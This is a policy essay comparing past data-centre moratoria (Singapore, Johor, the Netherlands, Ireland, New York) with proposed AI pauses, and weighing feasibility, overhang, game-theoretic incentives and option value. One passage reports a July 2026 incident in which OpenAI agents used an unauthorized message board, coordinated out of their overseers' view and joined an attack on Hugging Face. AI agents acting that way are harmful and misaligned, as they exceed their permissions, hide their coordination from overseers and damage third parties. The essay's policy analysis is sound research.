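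Some companies are active in both Singapore and Johor. GDS, which won capacity in Singapore's first call, already owned 23% of Johor's live capacity by early 2024. Microsoft has invested in both places, and AirTrunk plans another 280 MW in Johor. Singapore's government seems comfortable with this arrangement. In *Four data centre proposals selected* (2023), EDB praised the winners for linking their new sites with offshore data centers "to complement Singapore's capacity."

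Even if every project lost to Singapore's pause had gone to Johor, those projects would make up roughly 11% to 27% of the 4,198 MW that Johor had in operation, under construction or planned in mid-2026. Singapore had been approving about 154 MW a year, which would have come to about 460 MW over the three years of the pause. If approvals had again grown two and a half times, as they had from one five-year period to the next, the total would have been about 1,150 MW.

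The pause could account for all of Johor's early growth, since even the lower estimate, 460 MW, is more than Johor had in operation in 2024. The later growth owes more to worldwide demand for AI and to Singapore's decision to keep rationing capacity after the pause ended. DayOne, for example, began clearing land for its campus in June 2023, almost a year after Singapore reopened applications.

Even without the moratorium, Singapore would eventually have run short of land and power, and higher prices would then have pushed some developers into Johor. The pause partly brought that move forward.

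This displacement has lasted longer than most because companies don't move finished data centers, whereas Amazon could bring its drone tests home when American rules changed. The pause relieved Singapore's grid and helped the country meet its climate commitments, but it did much less to reduce global emissions because many of the servers now run on Malaysian electricity.

### Limits in Johor

Johor has since developed the same worries as Singapore. It rejected about 30% of the data center applications it received between June and October 2024, mostly because the operators had not shown that they would use resources sustainably. In late 2025 it banned two categories of data center that need up to 50 million liters of water a day. Malaysia's first protests of this kind took place in 2026, over a complex in the south of the state.

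Johor has approved 21 million liters of treated water a day for 19 data centers, which had asked for 73 million, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Only 21mil litres per day of treated water approved for data centres* (2026). The approved amount is about 1% of the state's supply. It would cool about 500 MW of data center capacity, based on AMRO's estimate of what data centers typically need, so large operators will have to use less water or find other sources. One Chinese company already cools its servers with only treated wastewater.

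Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim told Parliament that Malaysia's national government had also stopped new applications for data centers unrelated to AI, according to EdgeProp's *Non-AI data centre investments curbed over water, energy concerns*. A halt meant to save water and electricity can therefore favor AI over other kinds of computing.

Developers may now be moving again, this time to Thailand. An analyst at the property firm Savills told Reuters that interest in the country was growing. Thailand had 859 MW of data centre capacity under construction in mid-2026, compared with 602 MW in Johor.

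### The Dutch ban on very large sites

On February 16, 2022, the Dutch government halted new "hyperscale" data centers, the very large kind that technology giants build. It used a preparatory decision, a planning tool that freezes land use while officials write new rules. According to CMS's *Netherlands prohibits creating hyperscale data centres until national guidelines are passed*, nobody could convert land or buildings for such a data center until national conditions were ready.

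Before the halt, local authorities decided where data centres could go. The Dutch government argued in its consultation paper that hyperscale sites affected more than a single municipality or province because of the energy they needed. The halt did not apply to projects with prior approval or to two areas that already had hyperscale sites, so Google could go ahead in Groningen, according to DatacenterDynamics' *Dutch government halts hyperscale data centers pending new rules*.

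Officials planned to finish the rules in nine months, and they had a draft by June. According to the minister's summary (Dutch government, 2022), municipalities outside the two exempt areas would have a year to change their plans so that no new hyperscale data center could be built, and permits requested after February 16, 2022, would stay blocked permanently. But the legal process was slow, and the government had to issue further preparatory decisions in 2022 and 2023. According to the last of these, published in the government gazette (Staatscourant, 2023), ministers still had to deal with advice from the Council of State, which reviews draft legislation.

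The final decree, Staatsblad's *Besluit van 20 december 2023* (2023), came 22 months after the halt began. The Dutch case is still one of the clearest examples of a halt that produced lasting rules. The government stated at the start which rules it wanted, began work on them immediately, and kept the halt only until they were ready. But the rules keep the ban in place across most of the country, so developers who had waited for the halt to end gained very little.

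### Grid connections in Ireland

Ireland's halt resulted from a shortage of electricity, especially around Dublin, where most of its data centers are. In November 2021 the energy regulator, the Commission for Regulation of Utilities (CRU), told grid operators to offer data centers connections only when this was consistent with the electricity system's needs. The CRU maintained that a moratorium would be inappropriate and contrary to government policy. But *CRU publishes long awaited final policy on data centre connections*, by the law firm William Fry, says the criteria were so strict that they amounted to one. The EU had similarly denied having a moratorium on GM crops.

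The regulator took more than three years to propose a replacement, in CRU's *Review of Large Energy Users Connection Policy* (2025), and published the final policy on December 12, 2025. It applies to all new applications from data centers. DLA Piper's *New Irish Large Energy Users Connection Policy* (2026) lists the criteria for those with a connection above 10 megavolt-amperes, roughly 10 MW:

- They must provide power generation on site or nearby that can be switched on when needed.
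- They must add new renewable generation equal to at least 80% of their annual demand.
- Grid operators must consider whether the site is in an area where electricity is scarce.

New data centres must generate electricity and be able to supply it to the wider market, according to The Irish Times' *New data centres must generate and supply electricity to wider market* (2025). These rules are a better fit than an outright ban because they address the power shortage that caused the halt. They also favour companies that can afford to build a power plant along with their servers.

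There are no figures for the Netherlands or Ireland comparable to Johor's, so it is hard to say where their lost projects went. Neither country has one obvious substitute just across a border, and a developer turned away from Dublin could choose among many European cities.

### American proposals

*New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (Data Center Watch, 2026) reports that fourteen American state legislatures had considered bills to restrict new data centers by July 2026. Until then, counties and towns had imposed most of the restrictions.

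| Proposal | What it would halt | How long | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maine bill | Data centers above 20 MW | While officials studied their effects | Legislature approved it, governor vetoed it |
| New York bill | Permits for data centers | 12 months | Legislature passed it in June 2026 |
| New York executive order | Data centers above 50 MW | Up to one year | In force since July 14, 2026 |
| Federal bill | New or expanded AI data centers above 20 MW | Until Congress passes an AI law that ends the halt | Not passed |

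ABC11's *New York won't build big data centers for a year* (2026) reported that Governor Kathy Hochul's order gives New York time to write rules that protect its environment and grid. She also wants developers to help pay for grid upgrades. Long and Webb report in *‘I wouldn't call it panic’* (2026) that the industry fears other Democrats will copy her.

A developer can leave New York for Pennsylvania more easily than it could leave Singapore for Malaysia, since it stays under the same federal law and often on a connected grid. It is too early to measure how many have done so. When the halt began, large projects in New York, including data centers, had requested more than 12,000 MW of grid connections. That figure is a poor baseline because, if New York's applications resemble Malaysia's, many of those projects would never have gone ahead even without the halt.

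Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced the federal bill in March 2026. Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version in June with nine Democratic co-sponsors (Broadband Breakfast, *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026). Any law ending the halt would have to prevent job losses, share AI's economic gains, keep data centers from raising household utility bills, and let communities reject projects (Oladimeji, *Ocasio-Cortez, Sanders unveil AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026).

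The bill sets no end date for the moratorium, which would continue until a new law "expressly terminates" it, as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*. Unlike under a sunset clause, the halt would continue indefinitely if Congress could not agree on an AI law, so anyone who wanted it to last would have a reason to block agreement.

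Unlike the other measures, the federal bill tries to limit displacement. It would restrict exports of AI computing infrastructure to countries without similar safeguards, according to w.media's *Bernie, AOC propose AI data center moratorium bill* (2026). Singapore had no such power over Johor, but the United States might, because American companies design most of the world's advanced AI chips. When the sponsors announced the bill, PBS's *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026) reported that it was unlikely to advance in either chamber. It will expire when the current Congress ends in January 2027, and its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it.

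## What would the proposed AI pauses do, and which past cases resemble them?

Most proposals to pause AI would stop companies from building more capable models. That makes them closer to past halts on research than to Italy's suspension of ChatGPT, which kept people there from using a model OpenAI had already built. The proposed pauses would last anywhere from six months to forever. As of December 2026, none was law in the United States.

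### The six-month letter

The best-known proposal is the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, dated March 22, 2023. Its signatories asked every AI lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. If labs did not stop quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. Labs and outside experts would use the pause to write shared safety protocols, and independent auditors would check that labs followed them. Policymakers would set up new regulators, track large concentrations of computing power and make companies liable for harm.

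The signatories wanted the pause to be "verifiable," but Fortune (2023) pointed out that they did not explain how to verify it. They also did not name anyone to decide whether the protocols were good enough, so the only firm term was the pause's minimum length. No leading lab paused, and Elon Musk, who signed, now runs a competing lab, xAI.

A footnote to the letter lists four earlier cases in which society "hit pause": human cloning, changes to the human germ line, gain-of-function research and eugenics. These are poor precedents for a six-month halt. The American gain-of-function pause of 2014 lasted 38 months and applied only to new federal funding, while the germ line moratorium set conditions so strict that it was effectively a ban. Eugenics fell into disrepute and was never paused to allow time for writing safety rules.

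Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, did not sign the letter because he thought it asked for too little. But he wrote in TIME that a six-month moratorium would be better than none.

### Calls to prohibit superintelligence

On October 22, 2025, the same institute published a much shorter statement about superintelligence, meaning AI vastly more capable than humans. Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) lists Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, among the supporters. More than 134,000 people have since signed, about four times as many as signed the 2023 letter.

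According to the Future of Life Institute, the signatories want to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and kept under control, and the public strongly supports building it. One signatory wrote in Asia Times that this was a call for a global ban, not a temporary pause. The proposal is formally still a moratorium because it has conditions for ending.

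Those conditions closely resemble the ones India set for Bt brinjal, a GM eggplant that must satisfy both the public and professionals. India's halt has lasted more than sixteen years. People who think superintelligence would be catastrophic may welcome conditions this hard to meet, but the prohibition is likely to last indefinitely.

Miotti (2026) argues in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* that governments should act now instead of waiting for another "warning shot," an incident that reveals a danger before it becomes a catastrophe.

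### The Sanders and Casar bill

Senator Bernie Sanders thought such an incident had already happened. In July 2026, about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents got access to an unauthorized message board and exchanged some 70,000 messages over a week. About 700 of the agents then took part in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. Tech Times UK's *Bernie Sanders Wants to 'Pause AI Development NOW'* (2026) quotes Sanders's September 3 post in response.

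That day he and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders' office, presents the bill partly as a way to hold Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to the promises each had made to stop or pause if their safeguards could not keep up with their models.

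The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and temporarily pause other advanced AI development. The pause would last until a new cabinet-level department had rules and a process for reviewing models. After that, companies would need federal approval to deploy an advanced system, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty." The United States would also seek international agreements and use export controls to prevent superintelligence elsewhere.

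The boundary between the ban and the pause is unclear. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, counts a system as superintelligent even if it only matches human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or if someone could easily modify it to do so. Many people would call that artificial general intelligence, or AGI. On the day of the announcement, OpenAI released Astra, a model that the company's president, Greg Brockman, said might qualify as AGI. If it does, the permanent ban could cover a product already on the market, and the new department would have to supervise its destruction.

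The temporary pause would end when a regulator finished its rules, as India's grounding of drones did. India's regulator took more than four years even though it already existed, and Congress would first have to create the AI regulator. The US government would have more reason to hurry than India did, because it would be losing tax revenue and military advantages, but the pause would probably still last years.

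### Anthropic's conditional offer

In June 2026, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, an essay on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors. They wanted the world to have the option of a pause so that alignment research (work on making AI systems do what people intend) and social institutions could keep up. They did not call for an immediate pause.

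Their conditions are demanding. Several well-resourced labs in several countries would have to stop on the same terms and be able to verify that the others had stopped. The parties would also have to agree on what starts the pause, what ends it and who judges. Favaro and Clark expect that Anthropic would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did so too. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had made a similar conditional statement that January, according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders.

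Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* criticized the company for giving few specifics and quoted the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, who did not think the essay was a genuine call to slow down. A promise to pause only if everyone else does commits a company to little until somebody builds a way to verify that the others have paused. Still, it is right to ask what would trigger a pause, what would end it and who would judge whether those conditions had been met. The 2023 letter specified none of these in usable form.

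Companies that agree among themselves to pause also risk breaking antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. Felstead (2026) warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that this law might prevent a coordinated pause. The Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on September 18, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. Publicly supporting a slowdown is very different from agreeing to one, but the suit may make company lawyers wary of joint talks. The biologists who postponed recombinant DNA experiments in 1974 did not have this worry because no company yet had a product at stake. A pause required by law would largely avoid the problem because the companies would be obeying the government rather than making a deal with each other.

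### A short pause or a long moratorium?

Proposed AI pauses can differ greatly in length. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Barnett and Scher (2025) distinguish a short-term pause from a long-term moratorium. They want governments to first build an "Off Switch," the technical, legal and institutional means to stop AI development on demand. Governments could then use it for a "Halt," a global moratorium on developing and deploying frontier AI. The Halt would last until researchers had justified confidence that they could resume without catastrophe, which might take decades.

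Barnett and Scher leave open how many countries must join a halt, and how soon. One country can pass a short pause alone and might lose little. A halt lasting decades would give every country outside it time to catch up, so it would need a treaty or something close to one. The 2023 letter called for a short pause, but by labs everywhere. The 2025 statement implies a long one. The Sanders and Casar bill would start with a domestic pause while American diplomats pursued a worldwide ban on superintelligence.

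They rate a Halt as having a lower risk of losing control of AI than any alternative they consider, such as a race led by the US government. They also call it hard to implement and "not a complete strategy," and expect it to delay AI's benefits. The diplomacy has barely begun. In September 2026, 22 countries adopted a declaration that AI must stay under human control, but President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI, according to Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*.

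### Which past halts come closest?

| Proposal | What it would halt | When it would end | Closest past halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | Training of models more powerful than GPT-4 | After at least six months | Recombinant DNA moratorium, 1974 |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Development of superintelligence | After scientific consensus and public buy-in | India's halt on Bt brinjal, 2010 |
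| Anthropic's essay, June 2026 | Frontier development in several countries | Not yet decided | Recombinant DNA moratorium, but with verification |
| Sanders and Casar bill, September 2026 | Advanced AI development, and superintelligence permanently | The pause ends once a new department has rules | India's grounding of drones, 2014 |
| Federal data center bill, March 2026 | New or expanded AI data centers above 20 MW | When Congress passes an AI law that ends it | Dutch halt on hyperscale sites, 2022 |

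The Italian order is not in the table because it did almost the opposite of what the 2023 letter asked for, although the two came within days of each other. The signatories wanted labs to stop training bigger models but keep improving existing ones, so ChatGPT could have stayed online. Italy's regulator cut off access to ChatGPT in Italy while OpenAI kept building models. The case is therefore good evidence about bargaining over a finished product but provides very little evidence about a halt on training.

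Meta's pause in Europe stopped only its training on Europeans' public posts. No government has yet halted frontier training as a whole. The closest precedents are past halts on biological research, but those mostly worked by withholding public funding, which AI companies don't need.

A pause on development could also turn into a halt on approvals. Under the Sanders and Casar bill, companies would need permission to deploy advanced models once the pause ended. If officials then approved none, the result would resemble the EU's de facto moratorium on GM crops.

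### What the law allows now

No U.S. federal law halts AI development or requires developers to get a license before training a model. By mid-September 2026, 11 AI bills had cleared committee, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The government does have export controls, which it used against Anthropic in June, and a voluntary framework for early access to new models.

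The draft SAFE AI Act would go further, but it would not pause the whole field. Its three sponsors, two Democrats and a Republican, published an outline on November 19. Jacobs describes "targeted emergency authority" to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The bill would also require safety frameworks and incident reports, and it would let states pass stricter laws. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (*The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026) write that it would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, though most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

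The emergency power most resembles the June order against Anthropic's models, because officials would stop one model at a time. It would have a much firmer legal basis than that order, which relied on an untested reading of export law. The limit on capability growth is closer to a pause, but it would slow development without necessarily stopping it.

Two other bills would also create a regulator in the Commerce Department that tests advanced models and can block dangerous ones. The MONITOR Act would require approval before any advanced model is released, while the FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three.

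### What does history say about restraint?

In his 2022 essay for Verfassungsblog, Matthijs Maas collected cases in which people delayed or gave up a promising technology, and grouped them by cause. Investors in England avoided mechanized sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. Political infighting delayed India's nuclear weapons program, and states gave up most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programs they started or considered. In a few of Maas's cases, people held back out of concern about risk.

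Maas concludes that restraint is more common than states' interests alone would suggest, but admits the motives are often hard to untangle. His survey can't show how often attempts at restraint succeed, because he collected cases of restraint but not failed attempts. He defines restraint as withholding a technology indefinitely, so his cases are more relevant to a ban on superintelligence than to a six-month pause.

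Maas was cautious about AI in particular. Past restraint was easier when a technology took years to build with nothing to sell along the way, when a single institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it. He thought these features were absent or weaker for AI. The first certainly is absent or weaker, since companies sell each new model while they build the next.

The most common objection to using GM crops as a precedent is that too much money and military power depend on AI. The EU could refuse to grow GM maize and still import GM soybeans for its livestock, but a government that gives up frontier AI may fear that a rival's army will have it.

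Countries have sometimes given up nuclear weapons despite their military value. Sweden gave up its nuclear weapons program in the 1960s, and in the 1990s Kazakhstan gave up the warheads it had inherited from the Soviet Union. But Swedish leaders doubted that a small arsenal would make the country safer, and Kazakhstan got American money and technical help. Few governments now doubt that frontier AI would be useful to them, and nobody has offered them a comparable payment to do without it. The objection that countries won't give up a militarily useful technology is therefore strong against a long moratorium that only some countries join, but weaker against a pause of a few months, which would set a leading country back much less.

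Campaigners have sometimes stopped a technology before anyone used it. In 2021 Harvard researchers postponed a test flight in Sweden for a solar geoengineering experiment after the Saami Council and environmental groups objected. An AI company would be much harder to stop this way, because a university has its reputation to protect and no investors waiting for a return.

### "Pause to do what?"

Sanders's post quoted the AI podcast host Dwarkesh Patel on how the OpenAI agents had organized themselves. Patel replied that pausing now would increase the risk of an AI takeover, and asked, "Pause to do what?" He would support a pause just before AI systems begin improving themselves very quickly, to make sure that those systems are well monitored, share human aims and can pass those aims on to their successors. He also warned that computing hardware would keep accumulating during a pause.

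During a pause, the signatories of the 2023 letter would write safety protocols, Sanders and Casar would set up a regulator, and Barnett and Scher would use the time for research on controlling AI. The regulator is the easiest of these to check, because anyone can see whether it exists and has published rules. But it can't require a reliable test of whether a model is safe if nobody knows how to make one. Research could produce such a test, though no one can promise when, which is why Barnett and Scher talk of decades.

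People who want superintelligence banned outright don't need a plan for the time a halt would provide, because their aim is to prevent the technology.

Patel's argument about timing is harder to answer. A pause that begins too early may use up political support before the dangerous systems exist. Yudkowsky gives the best reply in his 2023 essay, which is that the key thresholds may not be obvious, so a lab could cross one without noticing. Waiting for the right moment only works if people recognize it, and the July incident gives reason to doubt that they will. According to Sanders's office, OpenAI took almost two weeks to discover what its agents were doing.

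Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, has made a narrower proposal that is closer to Patel's position. He wants governments to license AI systems and halt work on the most dangerous capabilities, "in particular recursive self-improvement." That would target the process Patel worries about and leave most AI products alone. But regulators would have difficulty deciding where recursive self-improvement begins. Anthropic says Claude already writes more than 80% of the code added to the company's products and systems, so a regulator would have to separate ordinary programming help from an AI system building its successor.

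## Would a national AI pause hold?

If the United States alone paused frontier AI for a month or two, its companies would probably still lead afterwards, because the best foreign models are about six to nine months behind. If the pause lasted several years, they would very likely lose their lead, unless China also stopped or could not get enough chips. A pause by any other country alone would slow frontier AI less, because American companies build the most capable models.

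### What could move abroad

Model weights can move fastest, because they are files that a company can copy abroad in hours or days. Customers can switch to a foreign provider almost as quickly. Researchers take longer to move, but they tend to follow resources. Dan Wang writes in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* that many Chinese researchers work in the United States because the pay is higher and they get much more computing power. If a pause stopped the experiments that need that computing power, it would remove the second of these reasons. Amazon moved its drone tests abroad to avoid a much smaller obstacle.

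A company couldn't move its data centers abroad quickly. It could ship the servers, but it would need a building with enough electricity and cooling. Johor took until 2024, five years after Singapore's pause began, to reach about 400 MW. Chinese companies also have less money for construction than American ones. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* notes that Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft alone spent about $80 billion in 2025.

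A pause law could also bind American companies wherever they operate, which would remove much of their reason to move abroad. Some employees might still leave to join or start a foreign company. But even if no American lab moved, Chinese labs already have staff, chips and models, and could keep working while American labs waited.

### How far behind are China's best models?

Most recent estimates put the American lead over China in AI at six to nine months. Jake Sullivan, a former US national security adviser, put it at about six months, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026). Wang estimates six to nine months. Ahmed warns of a gap of up to nine months in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026).

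Scores on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities support a similar conclusion. A comment in the forum thread *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform* (2026) notes that the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro, released on October 23, scores 162. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro had passed that level six months earlier, on April 23. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the best open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) matches the cybersecurity performance of the top closed models from six to seven months earlier.

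*China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned China Daily, puts the performance gap at only about 3%, the lowest on record. That can be true even if China is months behind, and the lag in months is the better measure for judging a pause. On Epoch's index, Kimi K3.1 Pro scores only 2.4% below Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which scores 166, but an American model had passed Kimi's level half a year earlier.

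The American lead over Chinese labs might survive a pause as long as the lead itself. Chinese labs reportedly learn partly by distillation, training a model on another model's answers, and during a pause they would have no new American models to learn from. But they might speed up if American customers and researchers came to them. Abu Baker is probably right that a one-month slowdown would not lose the lead. A halt as long as the 38-month gain-of-function pause, however, would last at least four times as long as the lead.

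A pause would not remove the foreign models already in use. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot posted the weights of Kimi K3 for anyone to download, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026). No government can recall those copies, and anyone with enough chips can keep modifying them.

### Do chip controls change the answer?

Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the United States has room to slow down because its real advantage is having about nine times as much AI computing power as China (Wang estimates seven times). As AI systems take over more of the research, adding chips is increasingly like adding researchers, and it also allows more experiments to run at once. Chips are easier to restrict than most goods because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the advanced ones, using machines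 that only the Dutch company ASML supplies.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), also supports keeping export controls on chips. He calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" but wants to slow development and coordinate with China on safety. Anthropic has argued separately that America's main task is to avoid making it easier for China to catch up. The company competes with Chinese labs, so it would gain from the policy it recommends.

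Controls on chips do little to stop the spread of ideas. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, points out that governments can monitor computing power much more easily than research on algorithms. As algorithms improve, the same number of chips can produce a more capable model, so any chips outside the controls matter more over time. Parrack also considers what would happen if the controls failed, or if China pooled its chips in one project while American companies kept theirs apart.

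Parrack's argument supports slowing down better than stopping. Having nine times as many chips would not improve American models while the law banned training them, though it would help companies catch up afterwards. Chip controls therefore make a short pause much safer, but they probably couldn't protect the American lead through a pause of many years.

### Overhang

Catching up quickly could be dangerous. Suppose the computing power a company can afford doubles every year, and a pause stops all training for two years. The first training run afterwards could use four times as much computing power as the last run before the pause. Capabilities might then jump to where they would have been without the pause, giving researchers and the public less time to adapt than steady progress would have. Dwarkesh Patel warned about this stored-up potential, which is called an overhang.

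In AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, Jeffrey Heninger looked for the same pattern elsewhere. He examined several hundred graphs from 21 case studies of technological progress and a database with 135 entries, mostly on costs and production. An example had to show a clear trend, then a pause, then rapid growth back to the trend. The pause needed an outside cause, such as a war or a law, and the growth had to come from inputs that had improved during the pause.

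He found no good example. The closest was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939, when the Second World War diverted industry, and did not resume in earnest until 1963, when a car with a jet engine broke the record. Engineers had developed jet engines for aircraft in the meantime. Record speeds then rose very quickly for two years but didn't quite reach the old trend, and another pause followed.

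Fiber-optic cables fit the expected curve better, but their pause had a technical cause, because the next generation needed three design changes at once. Heninger also considered Prohibition in the United States, from 1920 to 1933. He could not find comparable figures for production costs, but people drank less after Prohibition than before it, which doesn't suggest that alcohol had suddenly become much cheaper.

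This is a good reason not to assume that a sudden jump would follow an AI pause. It is weaker evidence that a jump is unlikely, because the data did not focus on halted technologies, and AI Impacts does not say how many of the technologies had been halted. Heninger still thinks an overhang is plausible.

One of his explanations also applies less well to a national pause. He suggests that a halt slows progress in inputs such as chips because the companies that make them lose a major customer. But if only one country paused, foreign labs would keep buying chips, and domestic companies would still need them to run existing models. An overhang therefore seems more likely after a national pause than after a worldwide one.

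### Would the investment come back?

Some opponents of a pause have the opposite worry, that AI progress would hardly restart. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, published on November 30, wolajacy (2026) attributes recent progress to better chips and rapidly growing investment. Because investment depends on momentum and market sentiment, wolajacy predicts that a pause "probably equals an AI winter," a long period of declining funding and interest. Only the slower improvement in chips would then drive progress.

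Heninger partly agrees, arguing that investors and students might reasonably doubt that a temporary ban would end, and that skilled people who had changed careers would be hard to win back. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* also warns that a brief halt could become an indefinite de facto ban, citing human cloning and human genome editing. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, KatjaGrace (2026) argues that the risk of an extremely long pause is low because people are unlikely to forget such a valuable technology.

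An AI winter is most plausible after a long pause with no clear end. Field trials of GM crops recovered only partly after the EU's pause, but European farmers were still unlikely to get approved seed. By contrast, AI companies would have products to sell during a pause on development, and investors would have less reason to leave if they knew it would end in six months. Nobody has tested this. If only one country paused, some investment would probably go to companies abroad, so that country's AI industry might shrink while progress continued elsewhere.

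### When does a state gain by stopping?

A common objection to a pause is that each country does best by racing, whatever its rival does. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) use game theory to argue that this is true only under some conditions. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to prohibit superintelligence.

In the model, two states each choose once between racing to superintelligence and pausing to make it as safe as possible. A state that wins after racing has a 15% chance of losing control of the system, while a state that wins after pausing has none. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. If either state loses control, both lose C.

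Pausing reduces a state's chance of winning. The reduction depends on how uncertain the technology is, which the model represents by σ. Suppose two equally capable states compete for a prize that the winner takes entirely (W = 1), with low uncertainty (σ = 0.1). Each has a 50% chance if both make the same choice. If only one races, its chance is about 82%. The model's formulas then give these expected payoffs for one state:

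| Its choice | If the rival pauses | If the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 0.500 | 0.182 − 0.123C |
| Race | 0.695 − 0.123C | 0.425 − 0.150C |

For example, a state that races while its rival pauses gets 0.818 × (0.85 − 0.15C), or about 0.695 − 0.123C.

C is how bad losing control would be relative to how good winning safely would be. Pausing is the better choice once C is above about 1.6 if the rival also pauses, but only above about 9 if the rival races. Below 1.6, both states race. Between 1.6 and 9, each would stop if it trusted the other to stop. Carlsmith compares this kind of situation to a "stag hunt," in which hunters do best by hunting together, but only if each expects the others to stay.

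A state with a large lead has more reason to stop alone. If it would win 95% of the time when both race, pausing alone lowers its chance to about 81%, but by the model's formulas it still gains from pausing at any positive C. The rival, however, keeps racing against a paused leader unless C is at least about 3.9. This result is difficult to apply to the United States because the model does not convert a lead in months into a chance of winning.

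The model's "pause" is also milder than most proposed pauses. A state that pauses in the model slows down but can still win, whereas one that stopped developing AI could not win until it resumed. The results therefore apply better to careful development than to a moratorium lasting years. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge other simplifications, including that each state chooses only once and acts as a single decision-maker.

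A government must also believe the danger is large. The paper cites open letters, opinion polls and the founding of AI safety institutes as signs that concern is rising. But founding an institute is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a technological lead, so the institutes are weak evidence that any state would stop. Carlsmith argues that a country whose leaders dismiss the risk will race even if its rival pauses.

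### Stop now, or save the lead?

People who agree that AI may be catastrophic still disagree about when the leading country should pause research. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) wants the United States to pause as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that it is serious about a deal. Under his proposal, if negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, the United States would resume research as slowly as it could without falling behind. Lifland expects making superintelligence safe to take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead.

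Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, objects to stopping alone without a plan for what happens if others keep racing. Without a global pause, he would have safety-minded companies save their lead for the last possible moment, when researchers could study systems close to superintelligence. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, replies that a company could pause conditionally, work on safety and products in the meantime, and resume training if nobody followed.

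For a country too, a conditional pause is better than an unconditional one, but somebody has to judge whether the rival has also paused. Irving admits that the evidence would be ambiguous. Officials could keep extending the pause while talks continued, or end it early because they distrusted China's promises. A fixed date for the decision would help, though legislatures have often moved such dates.

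A pause also has to cover the research that drives AI progress. Lifland estimates that delaying one large training run by six weeks, while research continued, would delay dangerous capabilities by only two to three days. Requiring companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using each new model for AI research would delay the full automation of that research by about two months. These model estimates are uncertain, but they suggest that a halt on training runs alone may delay dangerous capabilities by much less than the length of the halt.

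### The value of waiting

Waiting can be worthwhile even when acting now looks better on average, because it keeps a choice open until better information arrives. This benefit, called option value, is greatest when a mistake would be hard to undo.

Suppose a government must decide whether to let companies build a powerful AI system. There is an 80% chance that the system is safe and brings 100 units of benefit, and a 20% chance that it is dangerous and does 300 units of harm. The expected value of building it now is 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 300 = 20. The value of never building it is 0, so on present evidence the government should let companies build it.

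A pause costs 10 in delayed benefits and lost ground. If researchers use it to develop a reliable safety test, the government will allow the system only if it passes, which is worth 0.8 × 100 = 80. Otherwise it will allow the system anyway, for 20. If q is the chance of getting such a test, the value of pausing is:

80q + 20(1 − q) − 10 = 10 + 60q

| Chance of a reliable test (q) | Value of pausing | Value of building now |
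|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 20 |
| 10% | 16 | 20 |
| 1 in 6 | 20 | 20 |
| 50% | 40 | 20 |
| 100% | 70 | 20 |

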